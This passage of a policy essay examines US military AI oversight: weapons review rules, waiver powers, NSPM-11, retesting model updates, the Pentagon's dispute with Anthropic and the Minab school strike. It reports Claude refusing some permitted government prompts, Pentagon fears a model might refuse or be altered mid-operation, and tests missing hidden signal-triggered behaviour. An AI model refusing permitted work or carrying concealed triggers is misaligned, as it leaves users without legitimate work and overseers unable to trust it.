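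Maven fits the first row, or perhaps the second where its output goes straight to a weapon's operator. Software that helps a staff nominate thousands of targets can therefore enter service without senior review, while a drone that might attack a single lorry needs two senior reviews. An authorising official still accepts Maven's security risk, procurement officials decide whether to buy it, and a commander approves each strike. But the directive does not require any of them to confirm that Maven's nominations are accurate enough for the pace at which the staff will use them.

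The armed services also make the first decision on whether a weapon needs review. They must submit the weapons that require it and record why any other weapon is exempt. A working group of officials can advise them, but only if they ask. A programme office that wants to avoid a review therefore helps decide whether it needs one.

Some cases are hard to classify, even for people acting in good faith. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected.

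Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its users require an operator to approve each attack, so it is semi-autonomous largely because of how they choose to run it. The directive partly addresses this difficulty. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs a review, and commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon autonomously, unless that use is also exempt.

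AI agents are even harder to classify. An agent might detect a launcher, request another satellite image, draft the strike order and reserve an aircraft, all before an officer looks at the result. It may not count as a weapon because it never fires anything. Yet by the time the officer decides whether to approve the strike, the agent has made most of the choices that led to it. Just Security calls for the revised directive to classify such systems. This gap seems more urgent than the wording of "human judgment".

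### The Barrier Removal Board

The deputy secretary's waiver applies to one review in urgent cases. The Pentagon created a much broader power in January 2026. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three memoranda, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as an agenda for working at wartime speed. The Department of War's AI strategy (2026) aims to accelerate American "military AI dominance".

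According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the strategy gave the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, the power to waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez's official account of Hegseth's speech launching the agenda, adds that the barrier-removal team can take other obstacles to the deputy secretary. Hegseth listed security authorisation and "test and evaluation" among the barriers and said the department would treat them as operational risks.

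Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so under a literal reading of its power, the board could waive the senior review, and even the testing rules, without the urgent need that the directive requires. The board cannot waive the law of war or the statutory duty to protect government information. However, it could waive the policy that sets much of how officials carry out that duty, including the forms and the order of the steps.

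The barrier-removal team is part of the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. Under the directive, the same under secretary oversees the standards for developmental testing and helps to approve new autonomous weapons. An advantage is that this official knows which tests matter, but the office responsible for the quality of the tests must now also remove tests that cause delay.

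The effect of a waiver depends on the requirement it removes. If the Army no longer has to fill in a form that duplicates the Air Force's, it saves weeks and loses no information. Waiving a test of a detector over snow also saves weeks, but the detector is then delivered without anyone knowing how well it works over snow. Lopez does not mention any evidence that a programme must provide to get a waiver. A sensible minimum would be a written statement of what remains untested, sent to the unit with the software.

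The board may also be too slow for its purpose. If a programme has just missed a monthly meeting, waiting for the next one could use up nearly all of the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding a new model.

Hegseth also changed what reviewers should look for. He said that "responsible AI" would now mean "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and lawfully, and that the days of "equitable AI" were over. The 2023 directive still tells reviewers to apply the five principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Unless the department amends the directive, reviewers have to apply a principle that the secretary has publicly rejected. Truthfulness is also a poor substitute for the other four principles, since a detector can identify every launcher correctly and still not be governable because nobody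 can switch it off.

### What NSPM-11 ordered and what followed

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It replaced the Biden administration's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25). A framework published with NSM-25 banned certain uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 contains nothing comparable.

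NSPM-11 mostly directs other officials to write the details. The White House gave Defence Secretary Hegseth 90 days, until about 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. In June, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned him that 90 days might be too short to analyse the risks. The department had not published an updated directive by early December, so the 2023 version presumably still applies.

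The same 90-day deadline applied to a policy on governing AI in national security systems, which are networks used for intelligence, military command and similar work. The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office have to write it, including its reporting requirements. The policy could restore some of what NSM-25's framework contained, so EPIC's criticism, published four days after the memorandum, is partly premature.

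The standard TEVV methods were due about 3 October. The defence secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence must submit them to two White House officials, who review them before any publication. Parts of the methods may be classified. Officials could therefore have met the deadline without the public knowing, and it is unclear what happened to the methods or the governance policy. If the methods stay secret, outside researchers cannot check whether they deal with language models, where the Pentagon's testing rules are weakest.

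MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the chief AI officer at the Department of Homeland Security can now waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its bans on particular uses. The officer must consult colleagues, record the reasons and stay within the law and governmentwide policy. The directive covers the department's intelligence elements and national security systems. Now that NSM-25's framework is gone, the new governance policy is one of the few things outside the department that could limit such waivers.

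Experts disagree about how much NSPM-11 changes. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz both see merit in it. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. He notes that the Biden administration relied on a civilian standards body for voluntary tests of frontier models, whereas NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of their contracts. These tests could be more realistic because the agencies know their own missions, but fewer outsiders would see the results.

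Horowitz, whose Pentagon office was responsible for the 2023 directive, finds more continuity than change. He says an update to the directive was already expected and makes sense given how fast the technology is changing. He is more worried about whether officials will follow the memorandum's language on accountability, because the administration has often acted as if nothing constrained executive power.

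Both men's arguments bear on the documents that officials have yet to publish. The memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and commanders to remain accountable. It is fair to hold a commander accountable for using a detector over snow against its stated limits, but much less fair, and less useful, to do so for a fault that nobody tested for and the commander could not have found.

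### What Congress may write into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's senior review into law and set criteria for testing. The Barrier Removal Board could then no longer waive the review, which may be the draft's most important practical effect.

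The draft also says more than the directive about human judgement. An operator must be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it fails. The system must also keep records of how it selected its targets. NOTUS reports that the text still doesn't say what human judgement would look like. That seems right, because the draft lists features that a system must have, and a drone could have a working stop button even if its operator had no time to press it.

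According to NOTUS, the draft would also forbid the armed forces from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. That could extend the standard to planning software, which the directive mostly does not cover. A separate provision would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

The committee wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would help with almost every question about assurance, because there is little public evidence on errors in fielded systems. Its usefulness would depend largely on whether it covers decision-support software, and on whether units report wrong recommendations that analysts caught in time. Those cases are the best evidence of how well checking works, but they are the easiest to leave out because nothing visibly went wrong.

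Another section of the bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line and authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers who work beside the operators could run more realistic trials and start them sooner. But they would answer to a commander whose job is to field autonomous weapons quickly, so an independent office would need to see their raw results.

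None of this was law in October, when only the Senate's version of the bill had the section on the new command and the final bill was still pending. Hegseth had already announced his own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and a memorandum of 30 November sets a target of having it working at an initial level by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so the new command could begin work before Congress has settled the testing rules for its weapons.

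### British and NATO rules

The British Ministry of Defence has a wider rule, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which covers AI across defence, not only in weapons. It requires closer scrutiny of riskier systems, makes named senior officers responsible, and calls for assurance throughout a system's life. A British targeting tool would face scrutiny because a mistake could kill people, whether or not the tool counted as a weapon. JSP 936 therefore suits software like Maven better than Directive 3000.09 does. How well it works depends on whether the named officers have the staff and authority to refuse a system.

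The countries' descriptions of the human role are more alike than their procedures. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, compares the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" with the "appropriate human oversight" in JSP 936 and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". All three leave the word "appropriate" for others to interpret. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, set out what its members should aim for but do not name an official who must approve a particular system.

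The article describes an Australian officer who receives an AI-generated target recommendation at 2.47 am. An ally built the model, and an allied intelligence cell that the officer has never met has spent 16 hours studying the target. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94, and the officer has 90 seconds to authorise the strike. The officer asks the legal adviser whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. Australia has published no doctrine that answers the question, and the article argues that Australian commanders therefore, in practice, use whichever standard the ally has built into the tool.

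The confidence figure does not necessarily mean that 94 of every 100 such recommendations are right, and the officer cannot find out what it means unless the ally has shared its test results. The article proposes that the armed forces publish a grid with a rule for each combination of targeting phase, tempo and role of the AI. The officer would then at least know before the shift began what evidence to demand in those 90 seconds.

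NATO members could face the same problem with Maven. In April 2025, NATO said it had bought a version of the software for its operational command about six months after setting out its requirements, and called this one of the fastest purchases in its history. Choosing software that American forces already used probably saved a lot of time. But an American test in the desert is weak evidence of how the models perform in a Baltic winter, and a Dutch or Polish officer remains responsible under national law for acting on the result. NATO can safely reuse the American evidence only where conditions are similar, and would need to run its own tests elsewhere.

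### Whether rivals face fewer checks

The White House justifies faster adoption partly by saying that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". There is some evidence that Russia does. Just Security cites a Ukrainian intelligence account of the V2U, a Russian drone that appeared in February 2025 and can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator. The account comes from Russia's enemy in the war, and it does not cover how often the drone hits the wrong target.

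The claim is weaker as a description of China. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. In them, Chinese defence experts complain about many of the problems that trouble the Pentagon, including a shortage of good military data and difficulty testing AI systems. The articles don't establish which rules Chinese units follow, and most predate today's language models. But they suggest that at least some Chinese specialists regard unreliable AI as a military weakness rather than something to accept for the sake of speed.

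China's armed forces probably face less pressure from courts, journalists and an elected legislature. That may let them skip civil-liberties reviews or conceal a disaster, but it doesn't help their models recognise a tank in the snow. Like an American commander, a Chinese one who fields an untested detector will waste missiles on decoys and may hit friendly forces. Rivals can therefore do without the American checks that protect the public more easily than those that establish whether a weapon works, which are useful to any army.

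### Needless delay and duties without staff

The main argument for the reforms is that duplicated assessments and unaccountable delays slow security approval. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents NSPM-11 as a way to meet "surging demand" for AI while keeping clear lines of accountability. Outside the administration, Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed NSPM-11 on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group where Plummer works.

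Rules also go out of date. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be obsolete six months after officials write it. NSPM-11 requires a yearly review of Directive 3000.09, which is reasonable because the previous versions appeared more than ten years apart.

Critics mostly accept that the process could be faster, but they object that the reforms assign responsibility for speed and not for the checks. The Barrier Removal Board exists to cut delay, and a September memorandum on counter-drone weapons assigns every approval hurdle an owner and a deadline, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. By contrast, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) finds that NSPM-11 creates no body to enforce its ban on unlawful surveillance and similar abuses, and leaves enforcement entirely to commanders and agency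 heads.

Gallego made the most practical version of this complaint in his letter. He asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon unit working on such weapons, had any dedicated staff to analyse civilian harm. He also asked how the department would stop an enemy from tricking a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country. The ally might then close its bases or airspace to American forces, and the United States could lose far more time than it had saved by fielding the system a few months early. NOTUS reported about a week later that Gallego had received no reply.

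The other weakness is funding. NSPM-11 and the AI test range it calls for both depend on funds that Congress has yet to provide. The Senate draft would give the Pentagon's operational test office more work, while the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress's audit agency found that the office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

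Understaffing can cause the delays that reformers complain about. If ten people could review 20 systems a month, three could review six at the same pace. The other 14 would wait, and the delay would look like bureaucratic obstruction and a good reason for a waiver. Hiring seven more people would let the office review all 20 each month without dropping any checks.

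## Model updates and contractors' control over fielded systems

Even a fully staffed review office would have to repeat much of its work, because an approval covers one version of a system and suppliers release new language models every few months. The supplier also decides how the next version will behave. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, went to court in a dispute about how much control this gives a company over military operations.

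### Why test results go out of date

Claude does not change after installation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software, and has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Kane and Chaudhry's statement that generative models "change constantly" is therefore slightly misleading for a model on a military network. Because such a model changes only when it is replaced, testers know exactly when their evidence about it stops applying.

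A model update can improve average performance but make the model worse at one task. Suppose version 1 writes "possibly" before every uncertain name in a summary of intercepted messages, and analysts have learned to look for the word. Version 2 writes clearer summaries but leaves the word out one time in 20. Its overall score goes up, but analysts who rely on the word now treat some guesses as facts.

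Engineers also write standing instructions, or prompts, and usually adjust them by trial and error until they get good results. The same prompt may work differently with the next version of the model. For example, when told to list "confirmed" sightings, the old model might have listed only those with two sources, while the new one includes some with one.

If an updated model can use more tools than the previous version, such as a search engine or a messaging system, its mistakes can have larger consequences. Tests of its written answers would not show whether it sends requests to the wrong unit.

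Safeguards can differ even between models that a company offers at the same time. The commercial version of Claude has filters that can intervene when they detect a harmful request. The government version, Claude Gov, has only a monitor that records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A test of the commercial version would have been a poor guide to how often Claude Gov refuses requests.

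### The 30-day target

Holland & Knight note that Hegseth's AI strategy sets a target of fielding new models within 30 days of public release and makes it a primary criterion in future purchases. The target therefore affects which companies win contracts as well as how fast officials work. Kane and Chaudhry say NSPM-11 also sets a one-month deadline, but the White House set no number of days in that memorandum and asked only for "rapid onboarding" of advanced models from several vendors.

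Some checks apply to the supplier and do not start again with each model. Anthropic's top-secret facility clearance, for example, took 18 months of vetting. For a new version, staff would still have to

- confirm that the files are the ones the supplier sent, and repeat the security tests
- repeat the performance tests for each mission use
- check the prompts and the model's permission to use tools
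- rewrite the statement of the system's limits and tell users what has changed
- get the authorising official to accept the changed risk.

If the security work takes ten days, the official takes five to decide, and installation and briefing take another five, ten days remain for performance tests. Fixing one serious fault would probably use up all ten.

Kane and Chaudhry propose making provisional approval the default for models that change often, to save time on security. They would keep performance evaluation as a separate check that nobody can relax.

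Slow approval also keeps users on old versions. Suppose approval takes 12 months and the supplier releases a new version every four. Version 1 reaches users in month 12, just as the supplier releases version 4. Version 2 reaches them in month 16, when version 5 comes out. Users are always three versions behind. If the office can handle only one version at a time, version 1 stays in use until month 24, and users fall five versions behind before version 4 replaces it.

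Users can have the current version only if approval takes less time than the gap between releases. If approval takes 30 days and a new version is released every four months, they would have the current version about three-quarters of the time.

For a narrow task, a version that staff have watched for a year may be safer than a new one that scores higher on public tests. A delay in updating matters most when the new version corrects a dangerous fault or adds a useful capability. An office could give those releases priority and skip some of the others.

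### Counting the retests

Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Pentagon went from one AI supplier to eight on its most highly classified networks on 1 May 2026. The eight included xAI and Google but not Anthropic.

Suppose each of the eight companies releases three models a year and headquarters use each model for ten purposes, such as translating documents, summarising intercepts and drafting orders. That makes 24 releases and 240 combinations of model and purpose to test each year, or about one every working day. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon did not expand its testing staff or facilities to match the longer list of suppliers.

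Testers can reduce the work by sharing tests across missions. Suppose a tester needs ten days to test a model release for one mission. Four of those days are spent on issues that matter for every use, such as whether the model invents sources or obeys instructions hidden in a document, and the other six on the mission itself. For ten missions, running the common tests once per release instead of once per mission cuts the total from 100 days to 64.

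Testers can save more time by comparing versions. They put the same mission questions to the old and new models and examine the answers that differ. Suppose they spend two days on a sample for each of 12 uses, and do the remaining four days of tests only for the three uses where the sample shows a real change. Each release then takes 36 days of testing.

| Method | Days of work per release | Days of work per year |
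|---|---|---|
| Test all ten uses from scratch | 100 | 2,400 |
| Run the common tests once | 64 | 1,536 |
| Also compare versions before running the full mission tests | 36 | 864 |

At 200 working days a year, that is the difference between 12 testers and about four or five.

A comparison of two model versions has to cover individual answers as well as totals. Suppose the old version passes 180 of 200 questions and the new one passes 184. The new version may have corrected 14 old mistakes and introduced ten new ones. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time if the versions were equally good, so it is weak evidence of improvement. Users would also have to learn what the ten new errors are.

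A small sample can also miss a rare change. If the new version gives a worse answer to one question in 100, a sample of 50 questions has about a 60 per cent chance of missing it. That risk is probably acceptable for translating routine documents. For anything that contributes to a strike, testers should run the full tests after every update.

According to the California court's order, cloud companies and the Pentagon already test each new Claude model before approving it. They use prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the results with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not supervise the tests. The order does not give the number of tests or how long they take, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could do the same for eight suppliers.

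The Pentagon could also use fewer models for each purpose. With two suppliers per use instead of eight, the 240 pairs would fall to 60, and each headquarters would still have a spare. The White House blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", and Hegseth asks in his strategy for modular systems so that engineers can swap components quickly. But a spare helps in an emergency only if somebody has already tested it for that task and prepared its prompts, so two suppliers that staff have tested side by side would provide much more security than eight authorised suppliers with no tested replacement for the model in use.

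### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace all the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

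Anthropic objected to the use of its models in weapons mainly on performance grounds, saying it did not believe today's frontier models were "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons". On surveillance, it argued that a promise to obey the law was not enough, because AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied in February 2026 that the Pentagon had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. The dispute was therefore less about the Pentagon's stated plans than about whether a supplier could limit them by contract.

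On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

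The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. American forces used Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order.

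Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also cited the company's terms of service and its "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. She found that the first of the two laws applies when an adversary may sabotage a system, and that the government had no good reason to expect sabotage. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or read the Pentagon's prompts. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier.

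Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it was pleased with the ruling. But the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported Michael's announcement that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". A separate challenge to the second designation soon failed.

On 25 September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld that designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, as not requiring hostile intent. The Pentagon needed only a reasonable concern, and the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people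 could die as a result. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too.

The courts disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and the possibility of future updates.

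The risk therefore lies in the next version, which the Pentagon can test before installing it. Tests should find a crude change, such as a model that refuses every question about targeting. They could easily miss hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular signal, but that is a risk with any supplier. The government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models. Its argument for singling out Anthropic therefore depends on whether the company is less trustworthy than its competitors.

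Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

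### The control and termination clauses

In June, while both cases were pending, the White House turned the Pentagon's main concern into general policy. Under NSPM-11, national security agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable it, degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

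A contract can make it unlawful for a supplier to switch off a model, but the supplier may still be able to do it. If a headquarters uses a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier can cut the connection during an operation, and any court case would come later. If the government holds a copy on a network that the supplier cannot reach, as with Claude Gov, the supplier cannot switch it off.

Approval of modifications depends on testing. When a supplier delivers a new version every four months, the government knows that the model changes materially each time, but an official who has not compared the versions approves the new one without knowing what changed. Meeting the 30-day target without enough testers would therefore weaken the control this clause is supposed to provide.

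The clause also does not require a company to keep supplying new versions. If a supplier stops, the Pentagon's existing model works as before but gradually becomes outdated, which complicates planning for the following year without disrupting immediate operations.

The termination clause requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. It also covers subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for urgent operations or testing, but must report each one to two White House officials within 30 days.

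Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is probably the intention, given the timing, but the text does not mention usage limits. A company that bans a use in its contract but has no technical way to stop it arguably lacks the "capability to prevent use" that the control clause forbids. The same policies also prohibit unlawful surveillance and require AI to be reliable, so agencies could in principle use the termination clause against a supplier whose models keep failing tests.

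### Does a supplier's veto threaten availability?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander with 90 seconds to approve a strike cannot wait for lawyers at a company nobody elected. Michael told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but an arrangement like the one Michael described would be unworkable in combat.

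Planners can work around a fixed limit if they know about it beforehand. If one model's terms rule out autonomous weapons, a programme office can choose another model for that purpose and keep using the first to summarise intercepts. The main danger to availability is a limit whose meaning is uncertain. In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is much broader than the two limits in the court record. If the parties read the same terms so differently, the Pentagon had reason to worry, but clearer drafting could have removed much of the problem.

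Excluding a supplier also immediately reduces availability. Staff who remove a model from ten uses have to test a replacement for all ten. Trade associations told the California court that their members might have to re-engineer products for the Pentagon. In an October filing, 17 former national security officials cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills, as an example of what the government could lose by excluding a supplier, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

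The former officials also argued that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon now has an incentive to choose suppliers that set the fewest limits, while it cannot independently verify what any of them deliver.

Anthropic's limits were a weak check on the Pentagon, though. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce its terms by technical means. A company can also relax its limits to win a contract, and its competitors may never have had any. Kane and Chaudhry themselves see several problems with leaving such decisions to private firms.

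The Pentagon mainly risks losing information, because a supplier afraid of losing its contracts may withhold warnings about its model's reliability. Anthropic, which had trained and tested Claude, gave such a warning when it concluded that Claude was not reliable enough to control a weapon by itself. The government has published no test results that contradict this claim about Claude's performance.

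The government could get suppliers' warnings about a model without letting them stop an operation. Contracts could require suppliers to disclose the uses for which they consider a model unready, and protect them from punishment for doing so. An official who wanted to go ahead anyway would need independent test results for that use and would have to sign a written decision. The commander would at least know that the supplier had advised against that use.

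## Checking the intelligence that a system relies on

Warning a commander about a model's weaknesses does not protect against errors in the records the model uses, which other people wrote, sometimes many years earlier. If a record is wrong, software can work as specified and still recommend a target that nobody should attack. American forces appear to have made this kind of mistake on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, when they destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab.

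### How a correct record goes wrong

Suppose an analyst identified a warehouse as an ammunition store in 2012, from a satellite image of army lorries unloading crates. The analyst recorded the building's coordinates, its category, the evidence and the date in a database. In 2016 the army moved out and a furniture company moved in. Nobody checked the building again, so the database still lists it as an ammunition store.

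In 2021 a technician corrects the coordinates by a few metres. The record is now dated 2021, although the evidence about the building's purpose is nine years old. The record therefore needs two dates, one for the last edit and one for the latest evidence of how people use the building.

An analyst in another office might notice the furniture company's sign and write a note about it. If that office's system has no link to the targeting database, the target record stays the same. Command software then reads the record and puts a symbol on the map, perhaps over an image from last week that makes the old label look current. The software correctly determines that ammunition stores are on the commander's priority list and which aircraft can reach this one, and recommends a strike.

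Verification would reveal no fault, because the software meets its specification. A better image model might not help either, since from above a warehouse full of sofas can look much like one full of shells.

Combining many sources, as Maven does, can hide the problem. Suppose four sources label the warehouse an ammunition store. An officer may count four confirmations, but if three of the sources copied the label from the 2012 record, only one is independent. The officer can tell only if the software shows each item's provenance (where it came from and when).

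Old records contain many errors even if sites rarely change. Suppose 1 per cent of sites change their purpose each year. If staff checked every record a year ago, about 10 in 1,000 are now wrong. If nobody has checked for nine years, about 86 in 1,000 are wrong (1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 8.6 per cent). Few of those 86 sites would be schools, but a strike on any of them would waste a weapon and might kill civilians.

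### The record of the school at Minab

The Pentagon opened a full investigation in March and had apparently not published its findings by early December. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from officials involved in the inquiry who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which carries Bloomberg's report. The officials described an accumulation of small errors and missed opportunities rather than one catastrophic decision.

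Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh school and its grounds. President Trump blamed Iran, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

Published death tolls range from more than 150 to 182. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites the Iranian broadcaster Press TV's count of 168 dead, also including 123 children. Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives a toll of at least 175. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives the highest figure, 168 pupils and 14 teachers, but may have mistaken the total of 168 dead for the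 number of pupils.

The building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, so whoever first classified it as military was probably right at the time. A wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Bloomberg's images suggest that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

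Lawyers for the victims' families told a Tehran court that the school had operated since September 2015 and had 403 pupils, according to Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*. The lawyers represent one side of the lawsuit, but the date they gave for the school's opening fits the satellite evidence.

An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but the analyst's system was not connected to the main military intelligence database that informs targeting. It is unclear whether the analyst recognised a school or only saw new construction. Even a note about new walls would have been a good reason to look at the site again, and there were nearly seven years to do so.

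The old classification was still in place when Central Command prepared its targets for 2026. Its officers generated the strike coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still placed the school inside the base, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*. An official told Turse that a different defence agency had supplied the coordinates, but the information was long out of date either way.

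Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. He may have meant the whole site, on both sides of the wall. An active base would explain why planners wanted to strike there, but it would not make a working school next door a military objective.

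### Why nobody caught the error in 2026

Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. In past wars, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

Checking that a target fits the objectives does not confirm that the building is what its record describes. A Revolutionary Guard naval facility fitted the objectives well, so the software could have ranked it correctly on the information available. The faster process did not have to shorten the check on what the building was, but people who spend hours on a list have more chances to notice something odd.

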